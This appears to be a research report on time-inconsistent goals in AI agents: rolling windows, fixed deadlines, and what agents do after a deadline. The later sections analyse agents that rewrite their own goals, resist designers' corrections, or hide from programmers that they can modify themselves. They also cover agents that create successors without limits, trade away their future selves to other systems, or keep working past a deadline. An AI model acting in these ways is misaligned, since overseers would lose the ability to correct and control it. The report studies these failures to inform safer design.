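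Strotz showed that weights which depend only on distance are consistent in just one case, when they shrink at a constant rate. The theorem gives this quickly. Write f(n) for the weight of a reward n steps away, so that d(k,t) = f(t−k). Consistency between steps 1 and 2 requires a number α such that f(n) = α·f(n+1) for every n. Each weight is therefore 1/α times the one before it. Calling that ratio γ gives

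f(n) = f(0)·γⁿ,

which is geometric discounting. The case γ = 1, where the agent does not discount at all, also satisfies the equation, but the sums may then be infinite.

Strotz derived the result differently, working in continuous time. In the best plan, the weighted benefit of consuming a little more is the same at every date, since otherwise the person could gain by moving consumption between dates. A plan made today will still satisfy this condition tomorrow only if the weights fall at the same proportional rate at every distance into the future. In his example, a person dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 must give the two years the same relative importance when deciding in 1956 as when deciding in 1957.

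People do not seem to discount in this way. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) attributes such reversals to discount curves that cross. The person values the larger reward more while both are distant, but as the smaller one gets close, its value rises steeply and overtakes that of the larger one. As a result, someone who always plans to save for retirement instead spends the money each time a chance to save arrives.

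A rolling window reverses preferences in the opposite direction. While only the smaller, earlier reward is inside the window, the agent prefers it. Once the larger reward enters the window, both have full weight and the agent switches to waiting. The agent in the waiting problem therefore keeps saving even though it plans to collect soon, unlike the would-be saver, who keeps giving in to spending. Many of economists' results about human impatience assume that people become less impatient about delays that lie further off, so these results do not automatically carry over to agents with moving windows.

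### The one-step window

A one-step window also fails the criterion, because the agent gives step 2 no weight at step 1 and full weight at step 2. But this doesn't harm the agent at step 1, which doesn't value what happens at step 2.

Suppose the agent will choose at step 2 between a reward of 0.6 at once and a reward of 1 at step 3. With H = 1, the agent at step 1 counts only the reward at step 1, so it is indifferent between the two. Any plan it makes for step 2 is arbitrary, and the agent at step 2 may well discard it and take the 0.6. The agent at step 1 loses nothing by this, because in Lattimore and Hutter's model the history so far and the present action determine the present reward, and later choices can't change it. The agent may later have a preference where it was once indifferent, but its preferences at two different steps are never opposite.

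With H = 2, the agent at step 1 strictly prefers the reward of 0.6 at step 2, because the reward of 1 at step 3 is outside its window. The agent at step 2 counts both steps and strictly prefers the reward of 1. The same conflict exists for every longer window. Each time the agent moves forward a step, a new step enters its window, and it will give up reward at earlier steps to get more at the new one.

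The chain of daily deadlines from the previous section behaves like a one-step window whose steps are days. It fails the formal test at midnight, when the next day's weights jump from 0 to 1, but this failure is as harmless as the one-step window's. Because internal conflict comes from windows that overlap and move, a designer who wants a short horizon without it can use a fixed date, a one-step goal or a chain of non-overlapping periods.

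The one-step goal is also the limit of a discounted goal as γ falls to 0. With γ = 0.001, the agent at step 1 cares very little about step 2 and even less about step 3, but it ranks the options at those steps exactly as its later selves will. At γ = 0 it becomes indifferent between those options, so the one-step goal is a limiting case of the consistent goals.

### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

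An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees its changes of mind. A naive agent assumes that its later selves will carry out its present plan. It follows the best plan at each step and replaces it at the next, which is why the agent in the waiting problem waits forever. Strotz described two alternatives for someone who has learned to expect such changes. They can precommit, by removing or penalizing later options, or they can choose the best plan among those their later selves will carry out. Economists call the second kind of planner sophisticated.

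Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which all three differ. At step 1, the agent gives steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. It can stop at step 1 for a reward of 4 or continue for a reward of 1. If it continues, it can either stop at step 2 for a reward of 3 or take a reward of 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

| Course of action | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
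|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then stop | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue both times | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent starts on the plan worth 9. At step 2 it finds that stopping is now worth more, so it stops, an outcome worth only 5 as judged at step 1. A sophisticated agent predicts this and stops immediately for 8. An agent that could commit its later self to the plan without losing any reward would get the full 9.

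A sophisticated agent need not be maximising any fixed weighted sum of rewards, as Lattimore and Hutter prove with a pair of environments like the two compared here. Suppose the reward for stopping at step 2 falls from 3 to 1. The agent at step 2 would then prefer to continue, so the agent at step 1 can safely set out for the 9. It now gives up the 4 and takes the longer course because an option it never wanted has become worse. No consistent agent could make both this choice and the earlier one, because its single row of weights would have to rank the 4 above the longer course in one case and below it in the other, although neither course has changed.

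This makes sophisticated agents harder for an observer to predict. If such an agent turns down a long scheme, the observer cannot conclude that the agent places little value on it, because the agent may value the scheme but expect its later self to abandon it.

### The waiting problem as a game between selves

Lattimore and Hutter work out what a sophisticated agent does by treating its choices as a game with one player for each step. Each player chooses one action and evaluates the whole sequence of rewards using that step's weights. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player can gain by deviating alone, whatever has happened before its turn. They prove that at least one exists if the number of possible actions and observations is finite and rewards far enough in the future matter arbitrarily little, as they do with any finite window.

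In the waiting problem with H = 2, the agent at step k counts only steps k and k + 1. If it expects the agent at step k + 1 to stop, it waits, because the reward there is larger. If it expects the agent at step k + 1 to wait, it stops, because any later reward falls outside its window. Stopping and waiting must therefore alternate, so there are two equilibria: the agent stops at every odd step and collects 1/2 at step 1, or it stops at every even step and collects 2/3 at step 2.

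The same reasoning applies to a longer window of H steps. An agent waits if one of its next H − 1 selves will stop, and otherwise stops, so its stops must be exactly H steps apart. There are H such patterns, one for each possible first stop. With a ten-step window, the agent might collect anything from 1/2 to 10/11, depending on which pattern its selves expect one another to follow.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at step 1 can choose between the two equilibria for H = 2, since it moves first, and that it would do best to choose the even steps. But the definition of equilibrium doesn't require the agent at step 2 to keep to that choice. At step 2, the agent can stop for 2/3, but it prefers the odd steps, which would bring 3/4 at step 3. If it also chooses the best equilibrium from its own position, it waits, and the agent at step 3 can do the same. The sophisticated agent is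 then back to waiting for ever. To avoid this, the agent's selves at different steps need a way to settle on one pattern and keep to it. If they could do that reliably, the agent would already have much of what precommitment provides.

Lattimore and Hutter leave the selection problem open. They call it surprisingly understudied and see it as another reason to choose consistent weights.

Huang and Nguyen-Huu give a method for selecting an equilibrium in a different class of problems. They start with the agent's naive policy and find the best choice at each moment, assuming all later selves follow that policy. These choices become the new policy, and they repeat the process until the policy stops changing. Under suitable conditions it settles on an equilibrium, so each agent's starting behaviour determines which equilibrium it reaches. However, those conditions include decreasing impatience,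 which a moving window lacks.

In the waiting problem, the procedure never settles. The naive agent waits at every step. An agent that expects all its later selves to wait does best to stop at every step, since waiting would earn it no reward. But if it expects them all to stop, it does best to wait at every step, since the next reward is larger. Each round of reasoning reverses the previous round's answer, so the agent's final choice depends on how many rounds it completes.

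### Predicting the far future without valuing it

Bank regulators also use a moving window. Under the Basel II rules, they measure a bank's market risk over the next ten days and its credit risk over the next year, and these periods move forward with the calendar. Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, study investors who decide in the same way. They set aside sophisticated planning, in which investors predict what their later selves will do, because it would extend the horizon into the distant future. To predict tomorrow's decision, an investor must look as far as tomorrow's horizon, which lies one day beyond today's. Tomorrow's self must in turn predict the next day's decision, and so on. Cohen and Elliott conclude that the moving-horizon problem would then essentially disappear.

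They are right about what the investor has to predict. But the investor's own weights do not change, and the waiting problem shows that the difference matters. Suppose the problem ends at step 100, after which the agent can no longer collect. The agent at step 100 will certainly stop, so the agent at step 99 will wait and the agent at step 98 will stop. Working backwards, the agent stops at every even step and waits at every odd one. A sophisticated agent with H = 2 therefore waits at step 1 and collects 2/3 at step 2. If the problem ends at step 99 instead, the same reasoning makes the odd steps the stopping points, so the agent stops at step 1 and collects 1/2.

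The agent's first choice therefore depends on whether a date far outside its window is odd or even. Yet it would not give up the smallest reward at step 1 for any prize at step 100. Its short horizon still affects its behaviour, since an agent that valued all hundred steps equally would wait until the last one and collect 100/101.

A short window is meant to make a sophisticated agent safer by giving it no direct stake in the distant future. But distant events can still change what the agent does now, even if the designer gives them zero weight. The agent may also need a good model of the distant future, which would give it the knowledge a long-range planner would need.

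Cohen and Elliott also describe an advantage of naive investors. In their example, an investor who looks two periods ahead holds an asset and can sell it at any time but cannot buy it back. On their risk-penalising measure, holding the asset is worth about 0.19 in the first period, −2.68 in the second and 2.97 in the third. At the start the investor sees only the first two periods and plans to sell after the first. One period later the investor also sees the third, which outweighs the loss in the second, and so keeps the asset to the end. This change of plan turns a gain of 0.19 into a loss of 2.49 over the original two-period window, but raises the value from 0.19 to 0.47 over all three periods.

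They call a decision "dependable" if, whatever the agent does later, the result over the whole period is at least as good as under its original plan. They prove that a naive investor with a moving window makes dependable decisions if it can always drop the investment at the edge of the window. They accept that the investor has to consider the longer term if a decision brings obligations that outlast the window, such as a loan whose repayments begin after it.

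Their guarantee also relies on a final date by which the investor closes every position. If the waiting problem ends at step 100, the naive agent postpones until that step and collects 100/101, much more than the 2/3 it first planned. Without a final date, each new plan still improves on the last, from 2/3 to 3/4 to 4/5, but the agent never carries any of them out. A fixed end can therefore stop an agent with a rolling horizon from delaying forever, even if the agent's goal doesn't include that end, although the agent may wait until the last step.

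### How much nearly consistent weights can cost

A computer that rounds its numbers will usually miss exact consistency slightly, but Lattimore and Hutter show that small departures do little harm. They measure the harm by the agent's regret at step 1, which is the value of its best plan minus the value of what its naive selves actually do, both judged by the weights of step 1. This regret is at most the sum of the differences between each row of weights and the next over the steps that remain, up to the point where the agent at step 1 has nothing left to gain. If each row differs from the next by a total of 0.0001 and only the first 200 steps matter, the regret is at most about 0.02, where a single step can bring a reward of up to 1.

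The bound is informative for a discounted agent that can search only a limited number of steps ahead. Cutting off the search makes a consistent goal inconsistent, because each new search includes a step that the previous one left out. With γ = 0.9, the regret is at most about 2.3 if the agent searches ten steps ahead and at most about 0.05 if it searches fifty. (These figures use weights scaled so that each row matches the first wherever both are positive. Rescaling a row doesn't change the agent's choices.) When the search is long, the added step has a tiny weight, so the agent rarely has much reason to change its plan.

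For an undiscounted rolling window, the regret bound is uninformative. Each row differs from the next by 1, at the step that has just come into view, and the agent at step 1 can gain reward for H steps, so the differences sum to H. This is also the most reward the agent could count. Making the window longer raises the bound and the possible total together, so by this measure a long window is no closer to consistency than a short one. In the waiting problem with H = 2, the actual regret is 2/3, which is all the reward that the agent at step 1 expected.

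The bound cannot be made much sharper, because Lattimore and Hutter construct weights and an environment for which the actual regret comes very close to it. Their agent gives no weight to the present step and can either settle on a path that gives a reward of slightly less than 1 at every step or move on to a slightly better path. It always plans to settle at the next step, so it never settles, and it loses nearly all the value it could have had, as judged by its weights at the first step.

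Discounting within the window reduces the problem because it gives less weight to rewards at the window's edge. In the waiting problem with H = 2 and γ = 0.9, the agent at step 1 plans to stop at step 2. At step 2 it compares 0.667 with 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and waits once more, but at step 3 it compares 0.75 with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and stops. It changes its plan once and collects 3/4, the same reward it would collect with γ = 0.9 and no window. The regret bound counts this as a total loss for the agent at step 1, because its window did not reach step 3. But the full discounted value of stopping at step 3 is 0.6075, compared with 0.6 for the original plan, so the change was an improvement in Cohen and Elliott's sense.

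### Rolling windows in game-playing programs

Programs that play games such as chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead, choose a move and search again from the new position. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, even though a moving window might be expected to make them delay endlessly. They presume this is because few strategic games have rewards structured like those in the waiting problem.

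That reply fits the theorem, which guarantees that inconsistent weights cause a conflict in at least one environment, but not necessarily in all. In most games, an opponent also punishes delay, so a good move now may be unavailable two moves later. But the success of these programs is weaker evidence for rolling-horizon goals than it appears. Designers usually score the last position in the search by how promising it looks for the rest of play, which is much like the final term in receding-horizon control.

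Rewards that grow with waiting are easy to find outside games. An investment fund, a research project and a stock of training data may all be worth more next month than now. An agent that manages one of them under a rolling window could keep building it up and never use it. A designer who knows the environment well might rule out such cases, but an agent meant for many tasks will probably encounter some of them.

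### Fixed dates and fixed lengths

An agent that always adds up its rewards over the next thirty days is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it will disagree with its later selves. An agent that adds up its rewards until 30 June is consistent, as is one with an infinite, exponentially discounted horizon. Online discussions of AI design sometimes claim that a fixed time horizon makes an agent inconsistent, but this is correct only if "fixed" describes the length of the window.

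The inconsistency of a moving window adds no protection comparable to that of giving later outcomes zero weight, since the agent's later selves may abandon a harmless plan as readily as a harmful one. The same discussions sometimes present the inconsistency as a safety feature, because an agent that cannot stick to long plans is less able to carry out a treacherous one. A system that writes news stories, for example, might plan only one story at a time. It would never make today's story worse to gain influence over its editors next week, because it gives later stories zero weight. Its periods do not overlap, so its selves have no conflict, and a fixed deadline would remove the motive for next week's influence just as well.

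## When an agent would rewrite its own time preferences

A rolling-horizon agent does badly in the waiting problem because its later selves drop its plans. People in that position put money where they cannot reach it, or promise a friend a payment if they fail. An agent that can edit its own code could instead change the weights that its later selves will use. The argument that it would do so has four premises:

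1. The agent foresees that its later selves will weigh times differently.
2. It judges any change to itself by the weights it has now.
3. It can rewrite itself, or bind its later selves in some other way.
4. The cost of doing so is less than the gain.

Naive agents lack the foresight, so the argument applies only to sophisticated ones.

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) treat it as true by definition that an agent judges its future choices by its present weights. They argue that if an agent were content with its later self's choices, its present weights would already approve of them and the two selves would not disagree. This is right for an agent that ranks outcomes by a goal it holds now. But a designer could also build an agent that scores each future moment by whatever goal it will hold then, and such an agent would have no reason to protect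 its present weights.

Miller and Yampolskiy observe that people can rarely change their own preferences much. They think this is why economists had not, to their knowledge, modelled agents that can pay to make their preferences consistent. According to *Who Are I* (2021), a mathematical study of inconsistent planners, if no available commitment device would help, the agent's rational choice is an equilibrium between its selves at different times.

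### What binding is worth in the waiting problem

Whether rewriting its preferences is worthwhile depends on what the agent expects to happen if it leaves them unchanged. In the waiting problem with H = 2, the option the agent prefers most at step 1 is to stop at step 2 for 2/3. It can also stop immediately for 1/2, whatever its later selves would do.

| What the agent at step 1 expects of its later selves | Reward it expects without binding | Most it would pay to bind itself |
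|---|---|---|
| They will follow its plan (naive) | 2/3 | 0 |
| They will wait for ever | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| They will stop at odd steps | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| They will stop at even steps | 2/3 | 0 |

The naive agent would gain the most from binding because it will otherwise collect nothing, but it doesn't expect binding to help. If it could foresee its own delay, its reward would rise from 0 to at least 1/2, because an agent that expects to delay forever stops immediately. Binding would then add at most 1/6.

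With a window of H steps, the best plan is worth H/(H+1), so an agent that would otherwise stop at once would give up as much as H/(H+1) − 1/2 to rewrite its time preferences. This maximum is zero for a one-step window, about 0.41 for a ten-step window, and approaches 1/2 as the window grows.

The smoker described by Huang and Nguyen-Huu also gains much less from binding than from foresight. The smoker's best plan is to quit one unit of time from now, at a weighted cost of about 0.82 times the cost of quitting today. A smoker who foresaw that they would never quit later would quit today, so a binding promise to quit after one unit would save only about 0.18 times the cost of quitting today. The naive smoker, who lacks this foresight, never quits and loses far more.

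These amounts limit only what the agent would give up inside its window. With H = 2, the agent at step 1 would accept any loss from step 3 onward, because it gives those steps no weight. It might therefore bind itself by crude means, such as destroying equipment that its later selves would need. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent might make its future self less intelligent or corrupt that self's information, so that the future self defers to its more capable predecessor. They warn that a weakened self may also make bad decisions, but a rolling-horizon agent would disregard any whose effects fell outside its window.

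The agent also has to rewrite its preferences promptly. With a ten-step window, the agent at step 1 wants to stop at step 10, and the agent at step 2 wants to stop at step 11. If the agent leaves the rewrite until step 2, it will commit itself to step 11, which is worth nothing to the agent at step 1. In the waiting problem, a rolling-horizon agent that delays the rewrite by one step therefore loses the whole gain, even though it would wait at step 2 under either plan. This weakens one of Miller and Yampolskiy's reasons for expecting delay, which is that an agent racing to capture the resources of an expanding universe might not spare even a few nanoseconds to fix its preferences.

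### What the agent would turn itself into

Miller and Yampolskiy consider an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). On Tuesday the agent will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, so the agent prefers to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth only 15, so it takes the 16. If the agent can easily edit its goal on Monday, it can change the weight to 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two rewards are still worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

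The same substitution works for a rolling window. The original rule gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1 if n < H, and 0 otherwise. The edited rule changes the condition to n + m < H. Each step, m rises by one and the window shrinks by one, so after H steps every reward has a weight of 0. An agent that freezes its weights at step k gives itself a fixed deadline at T = k + H − 1.

The new weights are consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because each later row copies the first. Neither they nor Miller and Yampolskiy apply the substitution to a rolling window. The figures above and the consequences that follow can be derived from their definitions but do not appear in their papers.

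The agent that makes the edit is indifferent to everything after T, including which goal its successor then has. It could give its successor no preferences from T + 1 onward, or it could suspend the old rule only until T. In the second case, the agent begins step T + 1 with a new rolling window, foresees the same problem and freezes its weights again. Repeated rewriting would turn the rolling horizon into a series of separate periods, each H steps long, like the daily deadlines.

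The agent could equally well give its future self a goal unrelated to the original one. Its present weights give all these edits the same value, so it would choose between them based on tiny near-term differences, such as which edit takes the fewest operations. A designer who chose a rolling window to keep an agent short-sighted indefinitely could end up with one that stops caring after H steps, or one that pursues an arbitrary long-term goal from then on.

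### What theorems about goal-keeping assume

Rewriting one's own goal seems to contradict Stephen Omohundro's well-known 2008 claim that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. He argued that a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into theorems about three kinds of agent, all able to change themselves in any way at any time.

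Their "hedonistic" agent scores the future by the goal it will have then. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its own goal to a constant 1. It does so because every future would then look perfect, and it stops caring about chess. The "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goal but assumes it will keep following its present policy however it modifies itself. It is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. The "realistic" agent also scores the future by its present goal, but it correctly predicts how any modified version would act. They prove that every policy a realistic agent adopts will act as well as the original one, judged by the original goal. A realistic chess player leaves the bug alone because its modified version would lose games.

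The realistic agent foresees how its later selves will act and judges any change by its present goal, yet it keeps that goal. The first premise of the argument for rewriting does not hold for it, because its later selves will weigh times just as it does now. Everitt and colleagues define the agent's utility as a sum in which step t has weight γ^(t−1), so the agent compares future steps in the same way at every moment. It can therefore pass on its present preferences by leaving its goal alone. A rolling-horizon agent has to change its rule to do the same, because the unchanged rule would produce a different set of weights at the next step. Omohundro's reasoning supports both results, since each agent is protecting what it values now.

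Everitt and colleagues mention a case with the same structure, in which an agent is designed so that its goal changes as it learns more about what people want. A realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the later goals by its first one. They add that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. By the same logic, a rolling-horizon agent that had frozen its weights would resist any attempt to restore the moving window before its new deadline.

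Even for agents that discount consistently, their theorem covers only the situations that arise under the agent's policy, so a modified version may be disposed to act badly in situations it never meets. The theorem also requires that neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs about the environment depend on the modifications.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) shows, under some usual assumptions, that agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to do so. Its framework allows weights that depend on delay in almost any way, and one agent Hibbard discusses has a rolling window, counting every step up to a constant horizon equally. But his formula for the value of a plan applies the weights of the present moment to every later choice, as though later selves would use them too. The formula therefore describes a naive agent, which has no motive to rewrite itself because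 it does not foresee that its later selves will disagree with it.

Designers could deliberately build agents that ignore their own time-inconsistency. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes such agents from those that take the inconsistency into account. In its model, the inconsistency comes from changes to the reward function during a fixed-length episode, rather than from a moving window. An agent that takes these changes into account may want to preserve its current reward function, which could mean resisting a user's updates, a motive that the other kind of agent lacks. Ignoring the inconsistency caused by a moving window would likewise remove an agent's motive to rewrite its time preferences, but the designer would be giving up performance for stability, since the naive agent in the waiting problem never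 collects anything.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' theorem concerns agents that always choose the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by at most a small number ε in expected value, as judged at the moment of choice. They keep the assumption of a discounted goal with rewards between 0 and 1.

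Such an agent may adopt a modification that does great damage far in the future. A loss of δ at step t reduces the plan's value at step 1 by γ^(t−1)·δ, and the agent tolerates any reduction up to ε. The loss at step t can therefore be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum possible value of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps, and by step 67 the agent may be worthless by the standard of its original goal. With γ = 0.5, this can happen by step 9. Heavier discounting, which a designer might choose to keep an agent short-sighted, speeds up this deterioration.

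This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. They also find that other kinds of error do not accumulate. A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong goal, a slightly wrong picture of the world or the wrong discount factor loses no more than it would if it could not modify itself. If its goal is off by at most 0.01 at each step and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 at any time. A perfect optimiser never adopts a change that looks worse to it, but an imperfect one sometimes does.

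Tětek and colleagues propose the undiscounted case with a finite end as future work, but the main step of their proof also applies there. Under a fixed deadline T, every step up to T has a weight of 1, so a loss of δ before T reduces the value at step 1 by the full δ. The agent tolerates a loss of at most ε, and that limit doesn't grow as T approaches. After T the weight is 0, so the agent tolerates any loss. A deadline therefore protects against gradual deterioration better than a discount does before T, but gives no protection afterwards.

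### Successors without a limit

An agent with time-consistent goals has no reason to change its own time weights, because its later selves already agree with it. But those goals may still allow it to build another agent with different weights. An agent with a deadline at T cares only about what a successor does up to T, so when it delegates work to a new agent, it has no direct reason to give that agent the same deadline.

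One reply is that a successor with longer aims would do the near-term work worse. The hypothetical scheme from earlier brings in 0.3 per step during its long preparation, while honest work brings in 0.5. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and hands its work to a successor with no deadline and no discount. The successor starts on the scheme and brings in 3 by the agent's deadline instead of 5. The agent would give up as much as 2 to set a deadline for the successor, so in this case the successor would be time-limited too.

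The reply is sound for a successor that cares about the distant future from the start, if caring about it means giving up something now. It does not cover a successor that counts only rewards up to T and then switches to a long-term goal. Before T, this successor acts exactly as the original agent would want, and the original agent is indifferent to what it does later.

Towards the end, the agent will accept even the plain unlimited successor. With one step left, that successor can divert only 0.2, so if adding a deadline to its goal takes 0.3 in effort, the agent will leave the deadline out. The agent has the least reason to pass on its time limit just before the limit expires, when a successor is also most likely to outlast that limit.

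A discounted goal does better here because every future step keeps some weight. An agent with γ = 0.9 would prefer that its successor pursue the same goal forever. But rewards 100 or more steps away count for so little that the agent would give them up for a very small inducement or saving of effort.

### Trade with longer-lived agents

Other agents may induce a short-horizon agent to serve long-term goals. Suppose a robot has to fold some laundry, and its goal covers only the next ten minutes. Another system with long-term aims offers to help with the folding if the robot will leave behind a program that gathers money and computing power for that system over the coming years. Because the robot gives those years no weight, it will accept unless writing the program takes more time than the help saves. An agent that cared about those years would at least want compensation for the program's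 effects on them.

The rolling-horizon agent is open to the same offer when it rewrites itself. It must choose which goal, if any, it will have after T, and it is indifferent between the options, so a buyer could get the use of its later self for almost nothing.

The buyer needs some assurance that the agent will deliver. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced system might change its own goal to cooperate, bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. They note that this requires other agents to observe the goal at least partly. A buyer who could inspect the laundry robot's program before helping would not need to trust the robot. If the buyer cannot read the robot's goal, such trades are harder, although the buyer could still ask for a payment it can check, such as a password or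 a transfer of funds.

The trade can also work among many agents that all have short deadlines, as long as each is still working when the next one starts. Each could hand its assets to a younger agent in return for help before its own deadline. The assets would keep growing even though none of the agents cared about the distant future. This requires each agent to expect a younger one to trade with, so a designer could stop these trades by running the agents one at a time or preventing exchanges between them.

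The demand for such trades comes from whoever has the longer aims, not from the fixed deadline. The deadline removes the agent's own motive to gather resources for the period after T, but how much this helps depends on who else is in the agent's environment. A laundry robot that deals only with its owner is much safer in this respect than an agent that negotiates with other companies' systems all day.

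### Ways to reduce the pressure

Designers could penalize self-modification. In the waiting problem with H = 2, any penalty above 1/6 would deter the agent, and a penalty of 1/2 would deter it whatever the length of its window. The penalty needed grows in proportion to the rewards, however, so an agent that manages a large fund would need a far larger one than an agent that plays a game. The penalty must also fall inside the window, because an agent that counts only steps 1 and 2 ignores a penalty at step 3.

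Miller and Yampolskiy list further reasons why an inconsistent agent might leave its preferences alone. Its creators may have locked the relevant code, or the agent may dislike the change for its own sake. But they also point out that an agent can bind its future self without changing its goal, for example by signing a contract or removing options that would tempt it later, so neither reason is fully reassuring. They add that an agent might postpone the change to hide from its programmers that it can make it, so a lack of visible self-modification is weak evidence that the agent doesn't want to change.

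Everitt and colleagues give a reason not to write a penalty for self-modification into the goal. Some modifications are useful, such as those that speed up an agent's computations without changing its behaviour, and a penalty that spares them may be hard to write. The penalty is also unnecessary for a realistic agent with consistent weights.

An agent with a one-step goal has no preference at step 1 about what happens at step 2, so it has no incentive to bind its later self. But it also has no preference about which goal it will have at step 2, and would accept a different one in exchange for even the smallest immediate reward. A designer who relies on one-step goals therefore still has to prevent the agent from editing its goal.

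A fixed deadline that people renew gives the agent a longer period in which its plans hold, but the timing of the renewals matters. Suppose an agent in the waiting problem has a deadline at step 2 and foresees that its owner will move the deadline to step 3 at step 2, to step 4 at step 3, and so on. It is in the same position as the rolling-horizon agent with H = 2, and if it expects endless delay, it would accept a loss of up to 1/6 to stop the owner from renewing. If the owner instead sets a new deadline only after step 2 is over, the agent at step 1 loses nothing and has no reason to interfere.

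Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose an AI's utility function to pick one with time-consistent preferences. Renewal after each deadline keeps the agent's preferences time-consistent within each period. It also lets people regularly inspect the agent, and any successors and agreements it has made, before they let it continue. They have to check these things themselves because the agent's goal gives it no reason to leave things in good order for the next period.

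## What an agent does when the deadline may have passed

An objective with a fixed deadline T gives zero weight to everything after T, so every action after T has the same value, including doing nothing. The agent then has nothing to gain by acting, but it also has no reason to stop. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a study of how programs should decide under time pressure, includes this in its definition of a fixed deadline, under which later actions have no effect on utility.

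Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an encyclopedia entry on goals of limited scope, gives the example of the enchanted broomstick from Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, which has to fill a cauldron by 1 pm. The goal neither forbids the broomstick from destroying the world after 1 pm nor gives it a reason to, so its behaviour then depends on how its program chooses between equally good actions. A program that keeps its current plan until it finds a better one will go on pouring water.

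A designer could add a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing whichever action uses the least energy. That would work for an agent that is certain of the time, but if the agent has even the slightest doubt, its possible actions may not be tied.

### Why a tiny doubt keeps the agent working

Suppose the agent thinks the deadline is still open with probability p. Write K for the reward it has already collected and V(a) for the further reward that action a would bring if the deadline were open. The expected value of action a is then

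p·(K + V(a)) + (1 − p)·K = K + p·V(a).

K is the same for every action, and p multiplies all the differences between actions by the same factor, so the ranking is the same at any p above zero. For example, an agent that can file one more invoice for a reward of 1, or do nothing for 0, will file the invoice whether p is a half or one in a million, because 0.5 and 0.000001 are both greater than 0.

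More evidence about the time won't reduce p, the agent's probability that the deadline hasn't passed, to zero. The agent's clock may have run fast, or its record of when it started may be wrong. Under Cromwell's rule, a careful reasoner never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to something that could turn out either way, and no finite amount of evidence moves a probability all the way to either value.

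Arbital applies the same rule to doubt about whether a task is finished. Its broomstick gets the maximum utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full. Because its cameras might be faulty, another bucket always makes success slightly more likely, so it keeps pouring and floods the workshop. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behaviour entrenchment. In their example, an agent that needs a thousand paperclips makes a million, is 99.999% confident that it has succeeded, and still looks for ways to raise that figure. They suggest that goals with a date, such as making the paperclips before 2024, may be particularly immune to entrenchment, though it may still occur if the agent is unsure what time it is.

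If an agent is unsure both whether the job is done and whether the deadline has passed, the two probabilities multiply. If it puts the chance that the job is undone at one in 100,000 and the chance that the deadline is still open at one in a million, making more paperclips raises its expected utility by at most one part in 100 billion. This gain is still positive, so the agent stops checking after the deadline only if it is certain of the time or if checking lowers its utility.

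A late agent may also plan further ahead than it did before the deadline. Since p drops out of the ranking, the agent acts as though the deadline certainly had not passed, and plans for the time it would then have left. The scheme from the start of the report brings less than honest work under any deadline shorter than 28 steps, so an agent that knows it has 20 steps left works honestly. Suppose its clock later shows that the deadline passed 100 steps ago, and the only possible error is a fault that would mean 1,000 steps remain. Over 1,000 steps, honest work brings 500 and the scheme brings 986, so the agent starts the scheme. A deadline short enough to deter the scheme can therefore stop deterring it once the deadline has passed. This problem doesn't arise if the agent's only doubt is whether its clock is a few steps off, because it would then have only a few steps left.

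### Running costs

The conclusion changes if every action carries a penalty, whether or not the deadline has passed. Suppose one more action brings a gain of 1 if the deadline is still open, and the penalty is 0.00001. If p, the probability that the deadline is open, is one in a million, the expected gain is 0.000001, a tenth of the penalty, so the agent stops. It would continue if p were above one in 100,000, which is the penalty divided by the gain. The penalty needed to make the agent stop therefore depends on the possible gain. With a possible gain of 100, the same agent would continue at one in a million.

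The cost has to count after the deadline too. If the designer writes it as another reward that stops counting at the deadline, p multiplies both the cost and the gain, so the agent compares a gain of 1 with a cost of 0.00001 and carries on.

A cost that never expires gives the agent a stake in what happens after T. Running for another million steps would cost it 10 in total, so before T it would give up ten steps' full reward to make sure that nobody leaves it running or restarts it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* notes that a fixed cost per unit of time can't strictly exist if utility has a finite range, since the total cost would eventually exceed that range, and treats such costs as an approximation for short periods. A designer could limit the stake to 0.01 by letting the cost expire 1,000 steps after T. But once those steps are over, the agent may think that if its clock is wrong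 at all, neither the deadline nor the cost period has passed, and go back to work. The original problem would then recur 1,000 steps later. A very small permanent cost seems better, because it mainly makes the agent want to be off.

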